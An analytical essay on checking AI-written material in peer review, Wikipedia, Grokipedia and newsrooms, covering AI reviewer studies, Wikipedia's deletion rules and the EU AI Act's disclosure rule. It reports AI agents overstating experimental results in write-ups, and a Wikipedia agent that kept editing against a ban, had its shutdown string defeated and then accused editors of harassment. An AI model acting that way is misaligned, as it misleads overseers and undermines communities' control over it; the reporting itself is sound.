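This works better the harder the explanation is to fake. An author can read out a script that a model wrote, and reviewers can't question a recording. Open-source maintainers have the same problem with contributors who paste review comments into a chatbot. A live conversation would be a stronger test, but it would take up reviewers' time, which the conference is trying to save. Watching all 1,665 videos would take about 280 hours if each lasted ten minutes, though each reviewer needs to watch only those for their assigned papers.

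Putting authors' names on public submissions may matter as much as the video, because any colleague can then see who has submitted five thin papers. It adds no work for reviewers.

A clear video doesn't prove that the theorem holds, because people can understand their own argument thoroughly and still be wrong. Reviewers therefore have as much checking to do on the papers that remain.

### Machine-written reviews

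AI already does some peer review, often without the editor's knowledge. At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of reviews now show detectable AI use. Reviews with high AI scores were harder to read, focused more on theory and less on data, and covered a narrower range of concerns.

The editors' decisions correlated with human reviews but not with AI-heavy ones, according to Shy Cohen. Claudine Gartenberg, one of the editors, says that editors didn't know which reviews came from AI and so weren't discarding them on principle. The editors read the AI reviews and apparently found little they could use. If one of three reviewers submits such a review, the editor in effect has only two reviews without knowing it.

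The company behind Pangram also estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 75,800 peer reviews for ICLR 2026 in full, and it found signs of AI use in more than half, as *Nature* reported in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). The estimate has the same weakness as the journal's figures, and the company had an interest in showing that its product was needed.

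ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It announced that reviewers who broke the rules or posted poor reviews could have their own submissions rejected. This penalty has some force because many reviewers are also authors. Punishing poor reviews is easier to defend than punishing AI use, since an organiser can point to a false statement in a review without proving that a model wrote it. But someone has to read the review closely enough to notice the error, which adds to the area chairs' work.

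### Forty-five scientists compare reviewers

An AI system built for reviewing, with access to all of a paper's files, might do better than the chatbots that busy reviewers had write their reviews in the study by Gartenberg and colleagues. The AI conference AAAI has already used AI to review all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 edition, alongside human reviewers.

Researchers have usually tested AI reviewers by comparing their verdicts with people's. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, point out that people often disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

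Kim and colleagues took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals in the physical, biological and health sciences, for which both the original manuscript and the official reviews were public. Three AI agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts. The team split all the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, and 45 scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours rating them.

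The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score on all three questions | 60.0% (GPT-5.2) | 48.2% (each paper's top-rated reviewer) |
| Share of a human reviewer's points that another reviewer also raised | 27.1% | 25.8% |
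| Overlap between two reviewers of the same kind | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Average number of criticisms per review | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The second and third rows must measure overlap differently, since both include comparisons between two people.

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer of each paper, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. All three did better than each paper's lowest-rated human on every question. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of their points were ones no human had raised.

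Some of those points came from material that human reviewers often have no time to check. Three quarters of the papers came with source code, and half of all the papers had 18 or more code files. One paper described a method for simulating molecules that repeatedly solves a matrix problem while adding new states. If two states are almost identical, the calculation can fail. An AI reviewer found that the paper's code passed the matrix to a standard library without checking for this, and reproduced the crash with a small example.

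### Where the AI reviewers fell short

The comparison favours AI in one respect, because Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms. That forced them to choose their best, whereas people listed everything, including typos. If the composite score is roughly the share of criticisms that were good, GPT-5.2 made about 2.5 good criticisms per paper, and a top-rated human who wrote a review of average length made about 4.2. An author might well prefer the longer list, but an editor short of time might prefer the shorter one.

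The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that the human reviewers did not share. Three accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms. The AI reviewers lacked knowledge of the methods customary in a particular subfield, lost track of material spread over long papers and supplementary files, and treated minor issues as serious. The scanner that reported many of curl's ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities made an error similar to the last of these.

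Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers rather than replace them, largely because two AI reviewers' comments overlapped far more than two people's did. A panel of three models would therefore offer less variety than a panel of three scientists. This is a good argument against replacing people with models, but a weaker one against using several models in addition to people. In Litvak's test with planted errors, all the AI systems together found considerably more errors than the best one alone.

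The study also leaves out the papers that trouble editors most, since all 82 were good enough for a Nature-family journal to publish after revision. An AI reviewer that suggests sensible improvements to a sound paper may be bad at recognising one that lacks substance. The papers appeared between 2020 and 2025, so the models may have seen some published versions or their public reviews during training, which would have made the problems easier to spot. On the other hand, all three models date from late 2025, and newer ones are more capable. On an automated benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the scientists' ratings, the best of three more recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 50.5% on a measure that penalises both bad criticisms and missed good ones.

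Authors could use such a system before they submit, and Kim and colleagues have released one for that purpose. It saves reviewers' time if authors fix the faults it finds, but it could also make a weak paper look stronger if they change only the passages that drew criticism.

### When the write-up is wrong about the experiment

Reviewers usually have to trust an experimental paper's account of what happened in the laboratory, but there is reason to doubt that account when AI agents did the research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

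Epoch AI could tell because it could compare them with the human method and examine the experiments. An editor who received only the write-up could have done neither. An author's video would not have helped if the author had believed the agent's summary. But agents do their experiments on computers, so they can leave a complete record of every run, including the failed ones. A journal could ask for that record along with the paper and have an AI reviewer check the paper's claims against it, since few human referees would volunteer for such tedious work.

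## Encyclopedias: Wikipedia and Grokipedia

People mostly use an encyclopedia to look up things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing its mistakes and must trust the process that produced it. Volunteers write Wikipedia and restrict what language models may contribute. A language model writes the articles on Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, and people can only suggest corrections.

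About 250,000 active volunteers maintain Wikipedia's more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages (Espinosa Wang, 2026, *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*). Most edits appear immediately, and other volunteers check them afterwards. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them, but someone can break that contract in seconds by pasting in a chatbot's answer.

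Fewer people are joining to help clean up. In The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, a former chair of the foundation that runs the site calculates that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Edits rose by 37% over the same period.

### What Wikipedia bars

English Wikipedia tightened its rules in three steps. In August 2025, it allowed administrators to delete unchecked machine-written pages without the usual discussion. On 24 November, according to Willison (2025), it adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026, it extended the ban to existing articles.

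Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits editors from using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after checking, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, subject to separate guidance.

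According to the guideline, the ban exists because text from language models often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, one of which requires that reliable sources support what an article states. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's warning that even in light editing, a model can go further than asked and change a sentence's meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports it. A reader would have to open the source to find the problem, because the sentence would still read smoothly and have a genuine reference.

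Wikipedia also has rules against citing machine-generated text as a source and against wholly AI-generated images, as listed in *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*. Editors may strike out or hide discussion comments that a model obviously wrote.

### Deleting pages that nobody checked

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a seven-day discussion, which is far too slow if someone can generate a new one every few minutes. The fast-deletion rule, known as G15, covers pages that could only plausibly have come from a language model and that evidently had no reasonable human review. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* describes the evidence it accepts:

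- The text includes words meant for the person who prompted the model, such as "Here is your article about…", or the model refers to itself as a language model.
- The references are obviously false. They may name books or studies that don't exist, or link to something irrelevant, such as a paper on a beetle species in an article about computer science.

An administrator can confirm any of these in a few minutes without knowing the subject. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing explains that G15 is limited to the "most objective and least contestable" signs. The guide also lists habits of style, including promotional words such as "breathtaking", overuse of "moreover", and curly quotation marks. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* points out that these habits are not enough for a fast deletion on their own, because some people write that way too.

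A detector would catch more machine-written pages, but it would also wrongly flag some human-written ones. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* tested two detectors, set so that they wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. They flagged just over 5% of newly created English articles. Out of 1,000 new articles, about 50 would be flagged, nearly 10 of them wrongly. If an administrator deleted every flagged page, about one in five deletions would be a mistake, and the administrator wouldn't know which.

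A detector is also less useful because it estimates whether a machine wrote the page, while Wikipedia needs to know whether anyone checked it. A leftover chatbot greeting shows that nobody did. Anyone who doubts the verdict can look at the greeting or follow the link, but the author of a page flagged by a detector has no good way to dispute the score.

Like arXiv's suspensions, the rule mainly catches careless use of AI. Ilyas Lebleu, a founding member of Wikipedia's AI clean-up project, called it a "band-aid" for the most obvious cases. The guide to signs of AI writing warns editors against fixing only the surface signs, because that makes the deeper faults harder to find.

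Wikipedia now also tries to stop some of this text before it appears. Since 24 September 2026, the English edition's editing tool has warned people who paste in text containing hidden traces of a major chatbot. The warning should help newcomers who don't know the rules, though presumably anyone can ignore it.

### An agent writes about Long Bets

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing pages on AI safety and forecasting and created several articles. One was about Long Bets, a website for public wagers on the distant future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* judges the article a competent summary that could have passed a casual review.

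Volunteer patrollers, who look at every new article, recognised this one as machine-written and flagged it on 6 March. The account soon replied that it was an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude with the OpenClaw software, and promised on its user page to take responsibility for verifying everything it added. The November guideline already ruled out new articles by language models, so the promise made no difference. One editor silenced the agent with a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features, and another blocked the account. Editors later replaced the article with a redirect to another page, and the old text survives only in archives.

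The agent then returned to its own discussion page, where blocked accounts can usually still write. When an editor tried the string again, it had no effect, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent accused the editor of harassment and asked others to file a complaint on its behalf. Administrators removed its access to that page too. By then, over 36 participants had posted more than 140 comments in a wider discussion of how to deal with AI agents.

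The agent's operator thought this was an overreaction. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, he deployed the agent because he believed Wikipedia was missing important things and that the agent could do a decent job of adding them. He may have been right about the gaps, but editors can't hold anyone to an agent's promise to take responsibility unless its operator comes forward.

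G15 would have been of little use here if the article was as competent as The Wikipedian suggests. It took experienced readers to spot the style, and the agent confirmed their suspicion when they asked. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which hid its location and ignored warnings. Nobody knows how many others editors have missed.

### Who has to do the checking

Pages without obvious signs of neglect go through slower procedures, in which somebody has to check the sources. Wikipedia's artificial intelligence resources page reproduces deletion debates from April 2026 that show how much work this can be. In one, an editor checked the sources for an article about a book and found that two had the same author, who worked in promotion, and that one of the book's awards was for sale. In another, the article put a journalist's time in jail at "almost eleven months", but the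 source it cited put it at more than eleven. In a third, an editor objected that a 1958 chemistry paper did not cover the compound the article was about. A volunteer had approved that article the day before.

If one person has added 200 passages like these and each takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes 100 hours. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content avoids most of this work. It applies if the person is blocked for AI use, has become inactive or consents to a clean-up, or if editors agree that removal is appropriate. The contributions must also match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-generated.

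Editors may then undo the person's changes to existing articles without reviewing them. They attach a notice to any article that the person wrote almost alone. If nobody removes the notice within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions hold and deletes the page.

Any editor can restore the text, but must first check it against its sources, fix any errors and take responsibility for the result. This gives the work to someone who wants to keep the text, which is fairer than leaving it to whichever patroller finds the page. It is also the most useful part of Wikipedia's approach for other overloaded projects to copy. Wikipedia will also lose some accurate articles this way, especially on obscure subjects, because nobody cares enough to rescue them within five days.

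Wikipedia's policy pages give no totals for removals or the hours editors spend on them. Reviewers who supported G15 complained of a constant flood of terrible drafts. Their complaints are good evidence of frustration, but they don't show whether the rules have reduced the workload.

### How Grokipedia writes and corrects

Grokipedia went online on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, all in English. Castanet's *Elon Musk launches Grokipedia to compete with online encyclopedia Wikipedia* reports that Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". In a podcast interview that Espinosa Wang cites, Musk said xAI's Grok model had processed a million of Wikipedia's most popular entries, modified them, and added research from elsewhere on the internet.

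Much of Grokipedia was copied from Wikipedia. One article even has the same grammatical error as its Wikipedia counterpart, which says that a power station was "Commissioned on 1996". An editor who read the sentence would probably have corrected it. Readers could see a log of Grok's changes on articles that credited Wikipedia, but the power station article did not credit it.

Grokipedia's second version, which replaced the first around 20 November, introduced a way for readers to propose changes. IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?* explains that the AI evaluates each suggestion before changing the article. Espinosa Wang found no public guidelines for these evaluations and no identifiable authors or administrators.

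This makes it hard to say who is responsible for a mistake. xAI runs the site, but readers have no named editor to contact and no open discussion where they can dispute it. Wikipedia's editors are often anonymous too, but each change is tied to an account that administrators can block and whose history anyone can read. Whether someone holds editorial responsibility also matters under the European Union's disclosure rule for AI-written text.

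Grokipedia's corrections also depend on xAI keeping the system running. In August 2026, *Grokipedia ne répond plus* (Guyot, 2026) reported that no article seemed to have changed since 24 April. Suggestions were accumulating without review, and xAI offered no explanation. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that by the end of September Grok was again rechecking some articles and processing suggestions. For about five months, then, readers could report errors but apparently could not get them fixed.

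### What its articles cite

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the entire site, in the days after its launch. They found that 56% were adapted from Wikipedia and that these were on average 90% similar to the originals. They then compared the two encyclopedias' citations using Wikipedia editors' ratings of frequently cited sources.

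| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

As The Signpost remarks, Wikipedia unsurprisingly follows its own standards better than Grokipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison using academic researchers' quality scores for news sites, and got similar results. Sites in the upper part of the scale made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

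Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, which affects how to read the table. For every 100 citations on Wikipedia, about 13 are to reliable sources and 3 to unreliable ones. Grokipedia has roughly 200 citations for every 100 on Wikipedia, of which about 15 are to reliable sources and 11 to unreliable ones. It therefore has about as many reliable citations as Wikipedia, but many more unreliable ones. Citations to the worst sources are rare, but Grokipedia has 42 to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, while Wikipedia has none.

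In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) classified every citation by the type of institution behind it, so they didn't need reliability ratings. They began with 72 pairs of articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors revise most often, and used a language model to sort about 50,000 citations into eight categories. The share of citations to academic sources was about a third as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The share to think tanks and other non-governmental organisations was three times as large, and the share to user-generated content was four times as large.

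Heavily revised articles tend to be controversial, so this sample might have been unrepresentative. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert later expanded it to 1,000 pairs and, in September 2026, collected another 200 from a list of core topics. Grokipedia's article had a smaller share of academic sources than Wikipedia's in 69% of the 1,000 pairs and 88% of the core-topic pairs. With the newer data, the objection that researchers had studied only Grokipedia's launch version no longer holds.

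Triedman and Mantzarlis, however, found that Grokipedia relied more on academic sources than Wikipedia did. The findings most likely differ because Triedman and Mantzarlis looked at nearly all articles, including hundreds of thousands on minor subjects where Wikipedia cites mostly news, while Mehdizadeh and Hilbert looked at prominent ones. The two studies may also have defined academic sources differently.

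The Signpost also summarises a study of 17,790 article pairs by Yasseri and Mohammadi. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,662 words, compared with 6,280 on Wikipedia, and had far fewer references per thousand words. Their news sources leaned further right than Wikipedia's, most clearly on religion and history, but were still left of centre on average. The study could rate only sources with a known political score.

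These studies measure sources and resemblance, and an article with poor sources can still be accurate. The evidence on accuracy is mostly anecdotal. Content creator Nuseir Yassin judged a 10,000-word article about his career 95% accurate, but it had invented a marriage and a divorce. If an article that long makes 500 factual claims, 95% accuracy would mean 25 errors. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) thinks the site is full of errors but good at finding details on obscure websites.

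Wikipedia has accuracy problems too. According to heise online, a newspaper checked 1,000 random articles in the German edition and found problems in more than a third. About 20% contained outdated information, and almost as many contained false information. A similar check of Grokipedia would be more informative than comparing footnotes.

### What it would take to check everything

If a person spends 30 minutes on each article before it goes online, one million articles take 500,000 hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 278 years of work for one person, or one year for 278 people.

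Thirty minutes is too short to check many of Grokipedia's articles. At 240 words a minute, a 7,662-word article takes 32 minutes just to read. Verifying 50 of its claims at three minutes each would bring the total to about three hours.

| One million articles | Hours | Full-time staff for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes each, once | 500,000 | 278 |
| 3 hours each, once | 3,000,000 | 1,667 |
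| 30 minutes each, every month | 6,000,000 | 3,333 |

If each employee costs $50,000 a year, the half-hour check in the first row would cost about $14 million, which a large AI company could afford. If Wikipedia's active volunteers shared the work, each would spend two hours on it. A company that wanted a trustworthy encyclopedia badly enough could even do the work in the second row.

The third row is the main obstacle. A model can rewrite an article whenever the facts change, but each rewrite can introduce new errors. A publisher that requires people to approve every version loses much of the speed that made the model attractive. It could have them check only the changed sentences, as Wikipedia's editors do when they compare two versions, but this works only if the model leaves the rest unchanged. The experiments with planted errors also suggest that people would miss many errors however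 long they looked.

### The case for machine-written entries

Wikipedia's volunteers write about what interests them in the languages they speak. According to the Signpost's essay, Wikipedia has 160,000 articles in Hindi, which has 600 million speakers, and 80,000 in Swahili, which has 100 million. People who speak only Swahili can't read most of what Wikipedia covers in English. For them, an entry with a few errors may well be better than none.

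Wikipedia has long accepted machine-written articles. In 2002, a program turned census data into thousands of short articles on American towns. But a person had to approve and supervise such programs, and each sentence came from a fixed template and a table of figures, so anyone who checked the template and the table had in effect checked every article. A language model writes each article from scratch, so a reviewer who checks one learns much less about the next.

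Grokipedia added little coverage at launch. It was only in English, and just 3,536 of its articles (0.4%) lacked a direct counterpart on English Wikipedia. It did add length and detail. Keeping articles current is a stronger argument for machine writing, given how many German Wikipedia articles were out of date, but a site that stops updating for five months loses that advantage. Machine-written articles clearly cost the publisher little, but part of the work shifts to the people who find and report the errors.

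### What later correction can replace

Wikipedia depends on correction after publication too, and this approach works well for some errors. Yassin knew better than any fact-checker whether he had ever been married. He liked being able to correct the article without "begging an anonymous editor", and other people with errors in their Wikipedia biographies would surely feel the same.

But readers take much longer to report errors on pages with little traffic. Suppose one reader in 10,000 notices a particular error and reports it. On a page with 1,000 readers a day, the first report arrives after about ten days on average. On a page with ten readers a day, it takes about 1,000 days, or almost three years. In both cases, about 10,000 people have read the error by then. Processing reports faster doesn't help those readers, and a correction doesn't reach the search engines and AI models that have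 already copied the text.

Readers are least likely to catch errors on obscure subjects, where a machine-written encyclopedia has most to offer. Few people read these articles, fewer know enough to object, and the model may have used the only source available. Checking before publication is therefore most valuable for these subjects. On popular subjects, a publisher can reasonably rely more on readers to catch errors, provided the claim wouldn't do much harm in the meantime. A false report of a divorce can wait a day or two for correction, but a wrong medicine dose should not.

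Readers are also unlikely to report defects such as a missing counterargument or a one-sided choice of sources, because each sentence can still be true and have a working link. Wikipedia's editors argue about these problems on public discussion pages. Grokipedia's suggestion box accepts one correction at a time, and the model that chose the sources also accepts or rejects complaints about them.

Wikipedia could gain some of the advantages of machine writing without publishing machine-written text. Its guideline bars editors from using a model to write an article, but not from asking one which figures are out of date or which sources they have overlooked. Editors would still have to read the sources and write the text themselves.

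## News publishers and the European rule on editorial control

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers text, such as news, that an AI system has generated or altered and that someone publishes to inform the public "on matters of public interest". The publisher must disclose that AI generated or altered the text, unless the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds "editorial responsibility" for it.

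The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and publishers got no extra time. EU legislators postponed a different part of Article 50, the duty of AI companies to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, but only until 2 December and only for systems already on the market. Whether the rule covers an article depends on its publication date, so an article that a model wrote in July needed a label if it first appeared in August.

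Public interest is a broad category. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples such as an AI summary of a newspaper's report on a town council decision, or a lifestyle website's article about diets and a disease. The rule does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. Publishers based outside the EU must also comply if they expect readers there.

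### What counts as review

In the Commission's view, human review means that someone who knows the subject deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. It takes editorial control to mean that a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject a text because of its content. It does not count a spell-check, a review by another AI system or a cursory approval.

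In one of the Commission's examples, a model writes articles, a second model edits them, and a person checks their grammar before they go online. Overloaded publishers may find this workflow tempting, but all of the articles it produces need labels.

The publisher also loses the exemption if an AI tool rewrites an article's opening to attract more clicks after an editor has checked it, because nobody has checked the version that readers see. The law firm Stephenson Harwood advises companies to review their contracts with journalists and distributors, so that whoever makes the decisions about a text also has to label it.

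These definitions are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means, and the Act does not specify how thorough a review must be. A publisher could argue in court that a quick approval counts as editorial control, but the argument would be weak, because the rule would cover very little if any approval at all earned an exemption.

Publishers have to keep few records. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for showing compliance, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Signatories without established editorial procedures must record who holds editorial responsibility and what staff and steps they have allocated to review, but they do not have to document the review of any individual text. Established media companies can rely on their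 existing procedures, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) explains. The Commission also expects publishers to make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

A publisher can therefore have the required documentation without being able to show that anyone read a particular article. It is also unclear how much scrutiny existing procedures will get, and some newspapers' procedure has been to publish certain pages without reading them.

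### An insert that nobody read

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a special section called "Heat Index", which included a summer reading list. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the books on the list did not exist.

Marco Buscaglia, a Chicago writer, used AI to compile the list and did not check the result. King Features, a content distributor owned by the publisher Hearst, licensed the section to newspapers. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, an executive at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said that nobody there had reviewed the section and that the company had historically not reviewed the inserts it bought. NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* quotes an email in which Buscaglia accepted all the blame and added that the paper trusts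 the content it buys to be accurate.

Everyone who handled the section after the writer could assume that somebody earlier had checked it. Readers could assume the same, because the cover carried the newspaper's own name and, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025), did not mark the section as licensed content. King Features dismissed the writer. The newspapers took the section out of their digital editions and began checking it for other false material, according to the Associated Press' *Fictional fiction*. These measures dealt with one writer and one section, but the same thing could happen again unless somebody reads what the paper buys and looks up details such as book titles, which take about a minute each.

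If a European newspaper did this today, it would not be obvious who had to label the list. The duty falls on whoever uses the AI system under their own authority. It does not fall on a company that commissions work without deciding how the contractor uses AI, or on one that only passes on other people's material. A newspaper that chooses what to print does more than pass material on, but it could still argue that the duty lay with the distributor or the writer.

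### A product that failed its own tests

The Washington Post released its AI podcasts even though most of the scripts failed in internal tests. The feature, "Your Personal Podcast", turns the paper's reporting into an audio programme for each listener. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, describes an internal review in which testers rated scripts as publishable or not. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. The review concluded that further small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to improve the results much. The product team still recommended releasing the feature, with a notice that it was unfinished and could make errors.

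The Washington Post released AI-generated podcasts in December 2025. Less than 48 hours later, staff had found quotations that the software had invented or misattributed, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. Some podcasts also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position.

The failure rates probably make the scripts look worse than they were, since testers had instructions to fail any script they doubted. Even if half of the failures in the best round came from excessive caution, about a third of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish.

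The Post kept the podcasts running. A spokesperson defended the decision in TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, saying that digital products go through a trial phase and that the Post had clearly labelled the podcasts as a trial. Releasing unfinished software to learn from its users makes sense when they can easily spot a fault, such as a button that doesn't work, but a listener usually can't tell that a quotation has been invented.

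Nobody checked at the Sun-Times. At the Post, reviewers found the problem and the company overruled them, so more review would not have helped. The people responsible for standards needed the power to stop the release, which is close to what the Commission means by editorial control.

Personalisation also makes ordinary editing almost impossible. When every listener hears the same podcast script, an editor can check it for all of them in ten minutes. If 10,000 people each receive their own script every day, checking them all at that rate takes about 1,670 hours a day. A publisher could instead have editors check one short summary of each article and let the software only choose and order the summaries. The number of items to check would then depend on the number of articles, not the number of listeners.

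Article 50(4) may not apply to products like this one. Its second part concerns published text, and a script sent to a single listener may not count as published, for the same reason that a private chatbot summary doesn't. The rule on AI-generated audio applies to deep fakes, which are realistic imitations of real people, places or events. A synthetic presenter that reads the news isn't obviously a deep fake.

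### Quotations that nobody said

Mediahuis is a Belgian group whose newspapers include the Irish Independent and the Dutch newspaper NRC. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of its Irish company, wrote a newsletter about the press and democracy as a fellow of the group. In March 2026, NRC, which he had once edited, reported that 15 of his 53 posts contained quotations that did not appear in the publications he cited. Seven of the people he quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements he attributed to them (The Irish Times, *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material*, 2026).

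Vandermeersch admitted that he had asked ChatGPT and other AI tools to summarise reports, then worked from the summaries, wrongly assuming they were accurate. One post attributed to Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University, the claim that "immersive understanding" was the next frontier of journalism. When NRC asked whether she had said it, Bell replied, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot", according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026).

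The author should have checked the quotations against their sources. Mediahuis's newspapers had a second chance to do so when they reprinted some of the posts as articles, but evidently nobody there did. Editors may have hesitated to question someone who had so recently run the company.

Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch and removed eight articles from the Irish Independent's website. Its group chief executive said the company already had strict AI rules that called for diligence and human oversight. The rules were strict enough, but they depended on the writer to follow them. NRC found the problem because one of its journalists tried to verify some of the quotations and couldn't. If checking a quotation takes two minutes and each post contains five, an editor could have checked all 53 posts in about nine hours.

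The technology site Ars Technica had made a similar mistake the month before, when it ran a story containing quotations that an AI tool had made up. The story was about an AI agent that had published an attack on a software engineer for rejecting its code. The site took the story down after two days and later dismissed the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Ars already required clear labels on AI-generated material, but a writer who believes a quotation is genuine has no reason to label it.

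The trade publication Press Gazette keeps a running list of such mistakes, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), with cases from the Mississippi Free Press to The New York Times. The list cannot show how common these mistakes are, because nobody has counted the undiscovered ones or the AI-assisted articles without mistakes.

### What newsrooms allow

CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) observes that news organisations mostly have to write their own rules for AI. Their rules differ greatly. The Austin Chronicle (2026), a local newspaper in Texas, adopted a near-total ban on AI in September. The Stanford Daily, a student-run newspaper at Stanford University, has similar rules in its *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The journalism institute Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) is a more permissive model that newsrooms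 can adapt.

| | AI-written text | Other uses of AI | Checks and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Austin Chronicle | Banned in stories, headlines, newsletters and social media posts | Minor help with images, such as removing a background | New staff and contributors must agree to the policy |
| The Stanford Daily | Banned, as is editing with AI, including grammar tools | Searching and some information gathering | Several rounds of human editing; undisclosed AI text counts as plagiarism |
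| Poynter's template | Allowed | Allowed as an aid to journalists | Journalists try to verify everything, but chatbot answers may appear unchecked if the tool has safeguards and editors monitor it |

Impress, a British press regulator, is stricter than Poynter about checking. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Impress, 2025) requires human review of every use of AI that leads to published journalism. A newsroom following Poynter's template could offer readers a chatbot that answers questions about the news, but under Impress's rule someone would apparently have to review each answer first.

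Larger newspapers tend to use AI for supporting tasks. Tani reports that The New York Times gave staff tools that could eventually write search headlines and social media posts, while The Wall Street Journal has used AI to summarise stories that people wrote. Business Insider went further and published a handful of stories that an AI tool generated and a person edited. Stories like these would not need an AI label in the EU if the editing was real.

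A ban on AI writing is easy to explain, and it makes Article 50(4) largely irrelevant to newsrooms that obey the ban. Like the bans in open-source projects, it is hard to enforce. It also misses mistakes that enter during research. Vandermeersch's false quotations came from summaries, and Impress explicitly accepts the use of AI to summarise documents. A more useful rule would require the writer to supply a page, recording or transcript for every quotation, and an editor to open it. This would work whether or not the writer used AI, so it would also catch quotations that a person made up.

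Newsrooms also need a way to correct what they have already published. Ars Technica replaced its story with an editor's note that apologised and explained what was wrong, while some Mediahuis titles took articles down. Removing an article stops it from misleading new readers, but people who read the original may never learn which quotations were false, so a note in the same place is better. Bell warned that invented quotations are often impossible to remove once they are online. Personalised podcasts have no shared page for a correction, so the publisher would have to work out who heard the error and tell those listeners.

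### What a label tells readers

A publisher that signs the EU's code and publishes an AI-written article without checking it must put the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, where readers will see it at once, for example near the headline. The EU offers a free icon for this purpose. Researchers tested several designs in a number of member states. Participants noticed all of them but found icons clearer when a word such as "modified" appeared next to the letters.

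Readers can notice a label and still misunderstand it. Under the exemption, an article written entirely by AI needs no label if an editor checked it, so the label marks only AI writing that no editor checked. But the words "AI generated" describe only where the text came from, so readers will naturally assume that a person wrote any unlabelled article. "Written by AI and not checked by an editor" would be longer, but it would give readers the fact that matters most for deciding how far to rely on the article.

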